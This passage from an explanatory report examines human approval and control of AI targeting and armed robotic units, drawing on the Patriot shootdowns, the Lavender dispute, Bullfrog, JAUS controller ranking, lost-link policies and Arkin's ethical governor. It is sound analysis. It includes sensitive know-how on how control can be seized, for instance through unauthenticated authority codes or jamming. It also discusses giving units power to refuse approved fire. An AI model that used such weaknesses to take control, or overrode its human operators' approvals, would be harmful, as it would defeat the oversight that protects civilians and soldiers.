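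The second check removes nine-tenths of the false targets and about one real one. Three of the 21 remaining proposals are still wrong, so the captain can't be certain of a target that has passed both checks. The improvement depends on the second check being independent of the first. If it passes half of the false targets because it misidentifies the same tarpaulins, only 55% of the remaining proposals are real.

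At 90 seconds each, the first 48 decisions take 72 minutes. That is manageable if the proposals arrive over a whole day, but if they all arrive within half an hour, the captain can deal with only 20 in that time, and the tracks for the other 28 go out of date while they wait. Cutting each decision to 20 seconds reduces the total to 16 minutes, but she would probably only glance at most of the proposals. It would be better to have an operator or another kind of sensor make the second check before a proposal reaches her. She would then have 21 decisions, which take 31 minutes, although somebody else would have to find time for the first 48.

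### What a displayed confidence of 0.94 means

Many displays put a number such as 0.94 beside a proposed target, which is a score the classifier calculates from the image. An officer will naturally read it as a 94% chance that the target is real, but this is justified only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that 94% of proposals with that score turn out to be right. Testers can establish this only by checking many such proposals. The score also differs from the 94% in the example above, which is the share of enemy vehicles that the detector finds.

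A score that was well calibrated in testing can be badly wrong in the field. Suppose half of the maker's test images showed enemy vehicles. The odds that a vehicle was an enemy were 1 to 1 before anyone looked at the image, and a score of 0.94 raised them to about 16 to 1, multiplying them by 16. On the captain's advance, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the same score raises them to only about 16 to 49, or a chance of about one in four.

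Unfamiliar objects cause another error. A classifier that has only the labels "tank", "troop carrier" and "tractor" has to divide its score among them. A combine harvester under a net may get a high score as a carrier because it looks even less like a tank or a tractor. The captain would do better to rely on the tested figures on her reliability card than on this score.

### Ninety seconds to approve

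In a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, the author describes a commander who receives a proposed target at 02:47, with a confidence of 0.94, and has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The software belongs to a partner country, whose intelligence staff have spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The commander has never met them. The legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice.

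The commander has no written procedure for this and has to invent one. The commander first asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" and the legal officer answers after two seconds of silence. The commander then improvises a question for the partner's intelligence staff and approves the strike. It goes as planned, and the commander thinks about it for the next six months. The author thinks the commander was lucky to have invented the right process.

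The author describes this as an operational moment but doesn't identify the strike. The 90-second figure is less certain than it seems, because it comes from an earlier article in The Cove on US operations in Venezuela and Iran, which attributes it to defence analysts' projections for a few separate instances. Concern about speed is still widespread. Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* reports that the tempo of the American Maven targeting system in the 2026 Iran campaign added to a debate over whether people can supervise effectively at such speeds.

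According to the article, published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set a standard for approving targets that AI recommends, so Australians serving with a partner work to whatever standard the partner built into its tool. The article offers draft procedures for units to try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and any flag on the data, and the commander acknowledges each item by name. In another, staff flag a target if the data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model was recently updated. A second authority must agree to strikes above a set level of risk to civilians. In another draft, the legal officer asks five questions, and yet another requires a record for later review.

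The legal officer's questions cover much of the sequence above:

- Can we distinguish this as a lawful target on evidence independent of the AI?
- Does the proportionality assessment hold, given the estimate of collateral damage?
- Where did the data come from, and which flags apply?
- Do Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever the partner's standard?
- What would the commander ask with ten more seconds?

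The questions are good, but as written they run to 76 words. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the legal officer needs 30 seconds to read them aloud, which is all the time the scenario allows for legal advice, including the answers. Suppose the five answers take five seconds each, the read-back takes 15 seconds, and the second authority needs 45 seconds to hear the case and decide. The whole procedure then takes 115 seconds, not counting any time to study the image. For 48 proposals it would take 92 minutes.

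Some of these procedures justify the time they take better than others. Reading back the model's version is worth a few seconds, because the commander can look up how that version performed in tests. Reading back "0.94" may do harm if it makes a badly calibrated score seem more reliable. Flags take almost no time during the decision, since staff can attach them beforehand, but the proposed flag changes only the paperwork and the later review. If the partner supplies the whole system, every target will carry the partner flag and officers will soon stop noticing it. A flag would be more useful if the commander needed another source before approving a flagged target.

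Consulting a second authority takes 45 seconds in this example and could help the most, if that officer forms a view before hearing the commander's. If the second officer sees only the same screen with the words "commander recommends approval", the step mostly adds another signature. It makes sense to reserve it for the attacks that carry the most risk to civilians, as the article proposes.

Staff can also do much of the work in advance. In the scenario, the target was one of seven on a list that a combined operations centre had been working on since the previous shift, so staff could already have settled its identity, the independent evidence and whose standard applied. The final 90 seconds would then be for checking what can change late, mainly where the target is, who has come near it and whether the commander can still stop the strike. The captain cannot prepare this way for a vehicle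 that appears beside a barn. If her time runs out with questions unanswered, and waiting puts nobody in danger, she should let the target go. The Australian author makes the same point in closing, reminding the reader that "you can say no."

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 had even less time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first of the two shootdowns. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired in self-defence and hit the British Tornado.

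Several of the captain's seven questions would have exposed weak points. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it, because the programmers had based it on missiles from all over the world and not on those Iraq was known to have. The software had already used the missing reply to the query in its classification, so the missing reply wasn't independent evidence. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show. The missile battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft could answer.

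The crew couldn't easily ask anybody else because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board thought the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly if it had had a fuller picture of the airspace. Waiting would probably have helped too, since the software was likely to reclassify the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to trust the system, react quickly and engage early.

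An approval procedure can fail even when everyone follows it correctly. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and they found no negligence. The British board listed the rules of engagement themselves among the contributory factors.

In the second shootdown, a further check made matters worse. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how one battery mistook an F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports left everyone "increasingly confident", in the words of the military's summary, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary doesn't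 explain why the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. But the two batteries had the same equipment and reported to a centre that already believed it was tracking a missile, so the second report was much less independent than the check in the worked example.

The war also shows the effect of base rates. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who studied the incidents, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005) puts the number of coalition flights at about 41,000, so the two shootdowns amount to only about one in every 20,500 flights.

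Patriot crews had reason to fire quickly. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. A longer approval procedure might have let one through. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would call for a largely automatic system, but found such a system unsuited to conditions with some 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It recommended more operator control and a better shared picture. Hawley adds that operational tests had already revealed classification problems, but that the crews' training never covered them. Asking the operators to look harder would have done little to make up for that missing training.

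### The dispute over Lavender

Accounts conflict over whether Israeli officers approving targets in Gaza carried out the checks at all. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender was an AI-based program that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. They said that in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people and the army relied on it almost completely. They also said officers had general approval to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

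One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. He and his colleagues knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army often bombed these targets at night, while they were at home with their families.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to The Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom officers could attack. It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of each target's military advantage and the expected civilian harm. In a longer statement that June, the IDF (2024) noted that the media reports relied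 on unidentified sources. It also claimed, in a reply to The Washington Post carried by the NZ Herald, that its data tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made the process more accurate.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The IDF describes what its directives require, whereas the six officers describe what they and their colleagues did in the early weeks. An army can require analysts to examine each target independently while tired analysts spend 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts directly contradict each other about what Lavender is, and outsiders can't settle that because, as Sylvia notes, the IDF has given nobody access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) nevertheless concluded that four digital tools the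 Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The accounts of six people with first-hand experience are substantial evidence that approval was often perfunctory, but weaker evidence for exact figures such as the 10%. One officer's 20 seconds may not have been typical either. If the 10% figure is right, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, although the army didn't necessarily attack all of them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, compared with 925 hours at 90 seconds.

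The reported check would also have missed some of Lavender's errors, however carefully it was done. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman marked by accident, but not a man with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none, and the officers said that Lavender sometimes marked such men. The IDF's stated procedure would be a much better safeguard if analysts followed it. Records of how long each approval took and what evidence the analyst opened could show whether they did, but the IDF hasn't published any.

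### What Bullfrog's button controls

The US Marine Corps has chosen Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount made by Allen Control Systems, to shoot down drones from light vehicles. TechSpot reports an initial prototype contract of $6.2 million. The software finds, identifies and tracks a target, and the operator's only part in each engagement is to approve firing. The company's footage shows the gun switching from targets in the air to targets on the ground. The company says Bullfrog can identify and target people, but that software protections prevent it from attacking them without human oversight.

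An operator who has time and a wide image can still stop an attack by refusing it, so TechSpot goes too far in arguing that the final button press means little when AI selects, tracks and recommends the target. But the press controls only whether the gun fires at this object now. The software has already determined which objects the operator sees and in what order, and it keeps aiming after the press. At 850 rounds a minute, the gun fires more than 40 rounds during a three-second approval, wherever the tracker points it.

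Whether this is enough depends on the target. A drone diving at 100 km/h crosses the gun's effective range of 800 metres in 29 seconds, so the operator can't work through seven questions. But most of them can be answered in advance. The drone has nobody aboard, and the captain can decide before the mission in which directions stray bullets would be acceptable. The operator mainly has to rule out a friendly drone. If the target is a person at the edge of a village, the operator has to answer all seven questions at the time, but could press the same button after the same few seconds because the drone procedure has become a habit.

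An army that wants each press of the approval button to be a real decision can partly ensure this through the gun's design. It could require a separate mode for ground targets, which only the captain can switch on, and keep the button inactive until the operator has opened a wide image. Each approval could cover one track, a fixed number of rounds and a fixed arc of fire. If the tracker loses the drone and locks on to somebody on the roof behind it, the approval should lapse and the gun should stop firing.

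## Handling orders that conflict, arrive late or stop arriving

The captain can approve a target for good reasons and still cause a bad shot if another officer has just ordered the unit to hold fire. An order can also contradict a standing limit, as when she approves a target inside the clinic's no-fire area. Even when nobody disagrees, an officer may give an order based on a map that has since changed. A unit may also lose contact while its last orders are still in its memory. Rank can settle a dispute between two officers, but it can't resolve the problems caused by an outdated map or lost contact.

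### Unity of command over a borrowed unit

Unity of command is the principle that a force should answer to one commander for each task, so that a soldier under fire does not have to work out which of two officers to obey.

US doctrine divides authority over an attached force, meaning one temporarily lent by another headquarters, among commanders. An officer with operational control can organise the force and give it missions. An officer with only tactical control can direct its movements for a particular task. The parent organisation usually remains responsible for matters such as repairs.

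Suppose the captain's two units belong to a robotics troop at battalion. The troop decides when the units go to the workshop, the captain gives them missions, and for an hour the lieutenant directs where one of them drives and looks. If the troop recalls that unit for a software update ten minutes before the platoon crosses the road, the lieutenant loses his screen, even though the troop acted within its authority. The captain and the troop should agree beforehand that the mission comes first until the platoon is across.

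*Precedence, Authority and Command*, a chapter of US Navy Regulations, divides authority in similar ways. On a hospital ship, the ship's commanding officer controls the hospital's security and fire protection but normally may not interfere in how it assigns work or treats patients. Troops visiting a naval base follow the base commander's orders on common services such as safety and defence, even though he doesn't command them. By the same logic, a unit that drives into a neighbouring battalion's area should observe that battalion's limits on firing.

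Rank alone does not give an officer command. An officer in command has authority over everyone attached to the command, whatever their rank. A senior officer who is a passenger on a ship has no authority over its commanding officer, unless the passenger is an admiral eligible for command at sea. A visiting colonel therefore shouldn't be able to take over a captain's autonomous units just because he outranks her.

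A transfer of control needs a definite moment, because if each officer thinks the other controls the unit, nobody is watching its camera. A captain handing over to a lieutenant names the unit, the functions she is transferring and when they return to her, and the lieutenant confirms.

The captain also needs a successor. Madison and colleagues describe the battle of Goose Green in 1982, where the British were already struggling to judge their progress when their battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel H. Jones, was killed. Under the naval rules, a successor takes on the same authority and responsibility. The captain's successor would also need the list of what each unit may and may not currently do, so it can't exist only on her screen.

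### Two orders and one subordinate

Even in a clear chain of command, a person can receive incompatible orders from two superiors. Article 1024 of US Navy Regulations requires a sailor or marine in this position to inform the second superior of the earlier order and the facts. If the second superior insists, the subordinate must obey and then report the circumstances to the first. An officer must also show the second superior the original order, unless instructed not to.

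The article also requires an officer who diverts another from a task set by their common superior to report this to that superior immediately and show that the public interest required it. For example, if one lieutenant took over a unit that the captain had assigned to another lieutenant, he would have to tell the captain at once and justify it.

The procedure allows for the possibility that the second superior doesn't know about the first order. She gets one chance to reconsider, and the subordinate can't argue indefinitely. The first superior then learns that nobody is carrying out his order any more. All this assumes that the order is lawful.

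The subordinate may still worry about prosecution for disobeying the first order. In *United States v. Patton* (1969), an Army court noted that a subordinate can't be prosecuted for choosing one of two conflicting orders when nobody could obey both. The U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review's *United States v. Hill* (1988) shows how limited this protection is. At 06:30 on 15 June 1987, Seaman Recruit Hill was due both to start work in his ship's dining facility and to attend a muster for restricted men elsewhere on board. He did neither and stayed in his bunk.

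The court upheld Hill's conviction on both charges, although it treated them as one for sentencing. It held that the muster took precedence over the kitchen work because the muster enforced the commanding officer's orders, whereas the kitchen work was routine. Hill also had instructions to give notice if he couldn't attend, and the muster would probably have taken only a few minutes.

The judges added that, by military custom, a later lawful order governs when it contradicts an earlier one. They weren't sure which of Hill's orders came later, so they didn't base their decision on this custom. Neither case involved a weapon, but together they suggest that a corporal operating a unit should report a conflict immediately and then carry out one of the orders. Software needs a fixed rule to follow until someone resolves the conflict. Holding fire is the better default, because the captain can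 still order the shot ten seconds later but can't undo one.

### How JAUS chooses a controller

JAUS, the standard behind the control messages in the US military's ground-robot profile, resolves such conflicts by ranking control stations. Each station has an authority code from 0 to 255. When several stations request control of a vehicle's functions, or of a group of them, the access-control service gives exclusive control to the one with the highest code.

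The conditions for each step come from OpenJAUS's *AccessControl*, a page in a software company's reference to the standard. In this example, the unit has a default code of 50, the lieutenants' stations have 100 and the captain's has 200. The codes and the ten-second timeout are invented.

| Event | Message to the unit | What the unit checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lieutenant takes a free unit | Request control, code 100 | His code is not below the default of 50 | Accepted; the timer starts |
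| He keeps control | The same request, repeated within ten seconds | He is the current controller, and his code is still not below the default | Accepted; the timer restarts |
| Another lieutenant asks for it | Request control, code 100 | The current code of 100 is not lower than hers | Refused for insufficient authority |
| The captain asks for it | Request control, code 200 | The current code of 100 is lower than hers | Accepted; the lieutenant gets a notice that he has lost control |
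| The captain gives it up | Release control | She is the current controller | The unit is free |
| The captain's station goes silent | None | Ten seconds have passed without a new request | The unit is free |

A station can't displace a current controller that has an equal code, so if an army gives all its company commanders the same code, the first to take control of a unit keeps it. The custom cited in *Hill* favours the later order instead.

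Once the unit is free, it compares a new request only with its default code. If the captain's radio fails for more than ten seconds, any station with a code of at least 50 can take over. That helps her successor, but it would also let a neighbouring company take control if its station were in range. The lieutenant doesn't get control back automatically and has to request it again. The army can disable the timeout by setting it to zero, but then a destroyed control station could keep control of the unit until somebody with a higher code took over.

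The request contains only the code, so another layer, such as encryption keys, has to establish that the sender is entitled to use it. Otherwise an enemy could send 255. The written description in OpenJAUS has the unit ignore commands from other stations "unless from a client with higher authority", which could mean that the captain can give orders without first requesting control. In the table of steps, however, she gets control only by requesting it. Buyers should test which rule their vehicles follow.

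### The lieutenant's hold and the captain's order to fire

The lieutenant has control of one unit for the crossing, and a corporal in his platoon operates it. At 12:14 a soldier sees a woman and two children go into a shed 60 metres from an enemy carrier. The lieutenant tells the corporal to hold fire. Nobody adds the hold or the family to the shared picture, and the unit's camera was pointing elsewhere when the family went in. A minute later, the captain looks at a recent wide image that shows the carrier and an empty yard, and decides to attack.

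If the gun is under JAUS access control, the captain's station requests control with authority code 200. Because this is higher than the lieutenant's 100, the unit gives her control and notifies his station. From then on it ignores the corporal's commands, and when the captain orders it to fire, it shoots.

Every message in that sequence worked as designed. The unit could determine whose orders to follow, but the captain couldn't learn from the messages why the lieutenant had ordered the hold, or even that he had. The notice the lieutenant received contained only a code. His station could query the unit for the controlling station and its authority code, but the answer wouldn't include the captain's reason for taking over.

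Suppose the captain follows the naval procedure and orders the corporal by radio to fire. The corporal replies that the lieutenant ordered a hold at 12:14 because a woman and two children went into the shed. The captain can wait for them to come out, choose a smaller weapon or ask the lieutenant whether they have already left. If the captain insists and the attack is lawful, the corporal fires and then tells the lieutenant.

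The naval procedure works here because the corporal knows about both orders. Taking control electronically bypasses him. The procedure also depends on what the lieutenant told him. If the lieutenant said only "hold", the corporal can tell the captain about the hold but not about the family, and the captain has to ask why.

An extension of JAUS for ground robots partly solves this problem. The captain's station can request a handoff instead of seizing the unit, and the request includes a short written explanation as well as the authority code (OpenJAUS, *RequestHandoff*, 2019). The lieutenant's station may display the request for a person to decide, although OpenJAUS's *HandoffController* (2019) also allows a "non-human operator" to answer. An army should require a person to make the decision when the unit carries a gun near civilians.

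The lieutenant could read that the captain wants to attack the carrier, and he could refuse to hand over control. But he couldn't give his reason in the reply, because the possible replies in OpenJAUS's *ConfirmHandoffRequest* (2019) are codes such as granted, denied, deferred and timed out. The captain would learn that he had refused but not that there were children in the shed. She might then call him. If she was in a hurry, she could take control anyway, because the extension keeps the original access-control service and her code is still higher than his.

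### What has to travel with a hold

A better procedure would make the hold an entry on the shared picture, attached to the carrier or to the area around the shed. This is a proposal, and nothing in JAUS prevents an army from building it on top. The entry would state:

- who ordered the hold, and when
- what it covers
- the reason, with the image or the name of the person who saw the family
- what would justify lifting it, such as somebody seeing all three leave

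When the captain takes over, the unit sends her all active holds. If a hold covers her target, the gun stays locked until she lifts that hold by name. The unit then reports her order and her reason to the lieutenant, much as the corporal would under Article 1024.

The ranking of stations also needs an exception for stop orders. Under the written authority for the road, the lieutenant could narrow or cancel permissions, but only the captain could widen them. A single authority code covers both stopping and shooting, so whoever takes over the steering can also end a hold. With a separate stop command, the lieutenant's hold would stay in force after the captain took over, and she could still knowingly overrule it.

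Permission to fire should expire automatically, but a hold should last until a person lifts it. If a hold protecting a family expired after 60 seconds, the family could lose that protection because the lieutenant was too busy on the radio to renew it. Old holds will pile up, so the map can show a reminder to review them every ten minutes without unlocking the gun. The captain must be able to lift a hold alone in case the lieutenant is dead or out of contact.

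The extra data cause almost no delay, since a hold of 250 characters takes 0.04 seconds to send at 50 kilobits a second. Reading it takes perhaps ten seconds, during which a carrier driving at 30 km/h covers 83 metres. Calling the lieutenant might add another 30 seconds, bringing the total to 333 metres, and by then the carrier may have escaped or reached the platoon. If the carrier is already shooting at the lieutenant's soldiers, the captain can skip the call, but she still has to read why he ordered the hold.

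This delay occurs only when she takes control while a hold is active. If she takes control 30 times in a day and finds a relevant hold three times, reading those holds takes half a minute in total.

Headquarters can also delay a warning for far longer. Madison and colleagues cite the 2015 American air attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, said the organisation's call reached an American officer 12 minutes into the attack. Headquarters took another 17 minutes to realise the mistake, and by then the aircraft had stopped firing.

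### Standing limits and late messages

An order shouldn't override a standing limit just because it is newer. If battalion drew the no-fire area around the clinic, the captain's code of 200 gives her control of the unit but not the authority to move the boundary. The unit should refuse an order to fire there and show her the limit and who can change it. If she set the limit herself, she should have to change it in a separate step, so that she can't cancel it by tapping on a target.

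Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the captain approves an attack at 12:20:00 and cancels it five seconds later because a tractor has pulled up. A relay delays the approval by 20 seconds, so the cancellation arrives first. A unit that obeys whichever message arrived last would fire on an approval she had already withdrawn. A 60-second expiry wouldn't prevent this, since the approval is only 20 seconds old when it arrives. Each order therefore needs a sequence number, and the unit must discard any approval numbered lower than the last cancellation.

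An order that arrives promptly may still rest on an outdated picture. The captain's approval should identify the observation she relied on. If the unit has since seen a change that matters, such as somebody standing beside the carrier, it should hold fire and send her the new image. This check catches only changes the unit itself has seen, so it wouldn't have caught the family in the shed, whom only a soldier saw.

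### When contact is lost

Before losing contact, the captain has to decide what the unit will do without it. JAUS also has a service for this, in SAE International's *AS8024 JAUS Autonomous Capabilities Service Set* (2019), reaffirmed in April 2025. Someone sets how many seconds of silence count as lost contact. Once contact is lost, the vehicle can stop, continue its mission, drive to a chosen point or go back the way it came, according to OpenJAUS's *SetCommsLostPolicy*.

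All four options concern movement. The message has no field for permission to fire, so the army has to end that permission by some other means, especially if it chooses "continue mission". The army also has to coordinate the timers. If control lapses after ten seconds but contact counts as lost only after 300, the unit spends nearly five minutes with no controller and no lost-contact plan in effect.

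Stopping is the most predictable choice for a vehicle that loses contact. Friendly soldiers know where it is, and it won't run anybody over. But it may block the road, and the enemy can destroy or capture it. If a hill is blocking the signal, a vehicle that stops behind it will stay out of contact.

Withdrawing along the same path has a good chance of restoring the link, because the link worked there earlier. The vehicle has also already travelled the path, so it should be able to get through. But the lieutenant may lose his screen without knowing it, and friendly troops may have moved onto the path. An enemy who noticed the pattern could also drive the units back whenever he liked by jamming them.

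Continuing to observe suits a unit that is screening the road. The unit locks its gun, keeps a camera on the road, and stores its reports until it can send them. It may still be able to reach the lieutenant directly. It could go on watching while nobody receives its warnings, so after a set time it should withdraw by a route the lieutenant knows.

*Optimal Lost-Link Policies for Unmanned Aircraft* (Kim, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) addresses this kind of choice for a drone watching a wildfire near crewed aircraft. The method weighs the value of further surveillance against the risk of a malfunction or collision, and allows for the chance that the link comes back. The captain could make a rough version of this comparison. An uncrewed vehicle can wait on the ground more safely than a drone can in the air, which favours staying, but the enemy might capture the vehicle while it waits.

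The best argument for letting the unit fire under its earlier authority is that the lieutenant may be depending on it. If lost contact always locks the gun, the enemy can disarm the unit by jamming it just before an attack. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they wouldn't select and engage targets that an authorised human operator hadn't already selected. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has the same effect, because a unit that picked a new target while out of contact would be acting as an autonomous weapon.

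A target the captain selected before the link failed is a harder case, because the 2012 clause doesn't rule out attacking it. Finishing the attack two seconds after the failure may be defensible, but half an hour later the captain may have excellent reasons to call it off and no way to do so.

### How quickly permission to fire goes out of date

Simple geometry gives a rough answer. In the sample authority, the weapon's reach and the position error take up 214 of the 300 metres of clear ground, which leaves a margin of 86 metres for people's movement. Dividing it by a person's speed shows how soon somebody just outside the clear area could be in danger:

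| Who is approaching | Speed | Time until they could be in danger |
|---|---|---|
| A person walking | 5 km/h | 62 seconds |
| A person running | 12 km/h | 26 seconds |
| A car | 40 km/h | 8 seconds |

The captain would need more than a kilometre of clear ground in every direction to ensure that nobody on foot could arrive within ten minutes of an approval. She might have that in a desert but not beside a village.

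These are worst cases, and often nobody is about to enter the danger area. Suppose people enter it at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The chance that somebody has entered since the captain last looked is about 3% after one minute, 15% after five, 28% after ten and 86% after an hour, although anyone who entered may have left by then. The real rate depends on the place and the time of day, so a rate measured at dawn would not apply during a market.

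The captain's own soldiers may be in greater danger, because they plan to go to the barn. If the lieutenant's platoon sets off at 12:30, a silent unit that still has permission to fire at 12:31 could kill them. The captain should end every permission to fire near their route before they move. The lieutenant should also know which units haven't confirmed that their permission has ended, and keep his soldiers out of those units' arcs of fire.

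The sample authority is therefore right to end all permission to fire when a unit beside a village loses contact. The captain can accept a slower cut-off for a gun that shoots only at drones, if nobody lives where its bullets fall.

Permission given before the link was lost shouldn't resume when the link returns. The JAUS message lets an army require several seconds of contact with the previous controller before the link counts as restored, which keeps an intermittent signal from switching the vehicle back and forth. The unit should then send what it has seen and load the current boundaries and holds, and the captain has to look again before she approves anything.

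## When the unit judges that a target is wrong or civilians are at risk

A unit can lose its permission to fire because time runs out or the radio link fails, but its own software could also find something wrong with an attack. Suppose a closer look confirms that the vehicle by the barn is an enemy troop carrier, and the captain approves an attack. Three seconds later, the unit's camera picks up two people walking from the house towards the barn. The unit keeps its gun locked and sends her an image labelled "two possible civilians, 40 m from target". This message is an objection, a report that the unit has withheld fire or advises against firing, and why.

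Some weapons already have software limits on firing, as the Bullfrog gun mount does, according to its maker's claims. Units that re-examine and object to an attack their commander has approved are still mostly a proposal.

### What the judgement consists of

A unit's "judgement" is the output of one of three kinds of computation. A classification gives part of an image a label and a score, such as "person, 0.81". A rule check compares data with a stored limit, such as the 300 metres that the captain's written authority requires between a target and any possible civilian. A model's assessment is a general-purpose AI model's written response to the image, the order and the rules, such as "attack inadvisable, possible surrender".

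These computations go wrong in different ways. A rule check always gives the same answer for the same data, but the answer is wrong if the classifier has mistaken two people for fence posts. A general-purpose model may detect things nobody wrote a rule for, such as a white sheet tied to a gun. But a small change in the wording of the order can change its answer, and the reason it gives may not be what produced the answer. The unit should therefore state which kind of computation produced its objection. The captain can check "inside the no-fire area" against her map in a second, but if the unit reports only "attack inadvisable", she has to work out what the problem is.

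The unit still has no legal duties, and no court can try it. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, don't expect autonomous systems to be capable of moral responsibility in the near term, although such systems can carry out value-laden decisions that people have built into them. The gun locks under conditions that designers and officers chose beforehand. The captain should treat the objection as evidence about the scene and give it as much weight as the software's record justifies.

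### Four powers an army could give a unit

| Power | What it means | Cost if the software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To warn | The captain sees the reason, but the attack goes ahead unless she stops it | A distraction or a short delay |
| To withhold fire pending review | The gun stays locked until an authorised person releases it | A delay, and sometimes a lost target |
| To refuse finally | Nobody can release this gun against this target while the finding stands | A lost target, or soldiers left without support |
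| To fire on its own judgement | The unit selects a target and attacks without human approval | Deaths in an attack that no human approved |

If the captain is on the radio and misses the unit's warning, the attack goes ahead unless the unit can withhold fire, in which case the gun stays locked. Letting the unit withhold fire is therefore much safer for the people by the barn, though not always for the lieutenant.

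An army can justify letting an autonomous unit withhold fire without also letting it decide to fire, because stopping an attack requires much less information than starting one. An attack is lawful only if it meets every legal condition, so one failed condition is enough to stop it. Software that detects a red cross on a roof may have found sufficient reason to hold fire. If it detects no red cross, it still has very little evidence about whether the target is an enemy, what the attack would achieve or who is inside.

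Human approval also remains necessary. If the gun fires only when the captain has approved the target and the software has found no obstacle, the software can block attacks she approved but can't start one without her. As with conflicting orders, a mistaken hold is easier to correct than a mistaken shot.

The argument for letting a unit call off an attack is weaker in some situations. A unit that blocks nine out of ten approved targets has largely chosen the tenth, so testers should check what kinds of target it lets through. A missile that turns away from a hospital in flight still has to land somewhere, and if software picks the place, it is doing something close to selecting a target. People should therefore choose the fallback point before launch. Soldiers who depend on the unit for protection can also die if it holds fire.

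### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known system for blocking unlawful attacks. His "ethical governor" is a program between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It turns data from sensors and maps into statements such as "target identified" and "target near a hospital". It compares the statements with prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if any prohibition applies.

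If none applies, the governor checks for an obligation, meaning a mission rule that requires force against this kind of target. Without one, it blocks the attack. Finally, it searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If that combination would still do too much harm relative to the target's importance, it blocks the attack.

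An obligation to attack is unusual, since the law of war permits attacks but seldom requires them. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) use such obligations to connect each use of force to a person. Before the mission, the operator has to read every obligation, accept each one separately and type his name to take responsibility. They answer "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether a lethal machine has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order.

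Their design nevertheless lets humans override the refusal. The operator sees each prohibition he would violate, with an explanation, and must acknowledge it. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must then send separate codes. The system logs the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. In terms of the four powers, the unit can withhold fire and two humans together can release it. But Arkin and colleagues also write that it may be wise to omit the override so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing", which would give the unit a power of final refusal.

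Stopping the weapon needs only one person and no explanation. Arkin compared this control to "a big red button" in Communications of the ACM. The asymmetry is sensible, but the published logic handles it badly because a single override setting reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits fire and the operator presses stop, reversing the permission. If the governor then detects a child and withdraws its own permission, the same setting would reverse that decision and allow the gun to fire. The requirement for two codes might catch this in a finished product. A separate stop command, like the one suggested for the lieutenant's hold, would avoid the problem.

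The evidence for the governor comes from simulations. One scenario was based on a 2006 press report that the US military had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. When Arkin and colleagues tested the part of the system that advises operators, it correctly displayed that the mission required attacking such a target but prohibited attacks near cultural property. One of the experimenters played the user. The test showed that the program could retrieve the right rule, but it did not show that a camera could recognise a funeral.

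Arkin's design assumes that sensors will eventually distinguish lawful targets well enough, which the captain doubts when she looks at a tarpaulin. The last step is also weak because the researchers made up the values in the prototype's table, which matched five levels of target importance to the amount of civilian harm each could justify. No army has an agreed version of that table.

Even the cemetery rule is too simple. Not every cemetery counts as protected cultural property, and a protected site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, so the prohibition would sometimes block a lawful attack. A unit following the rule might also overlook the mourners at a funeral, whose presence matters more than the site's legal status.

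### The minimally-just weapon

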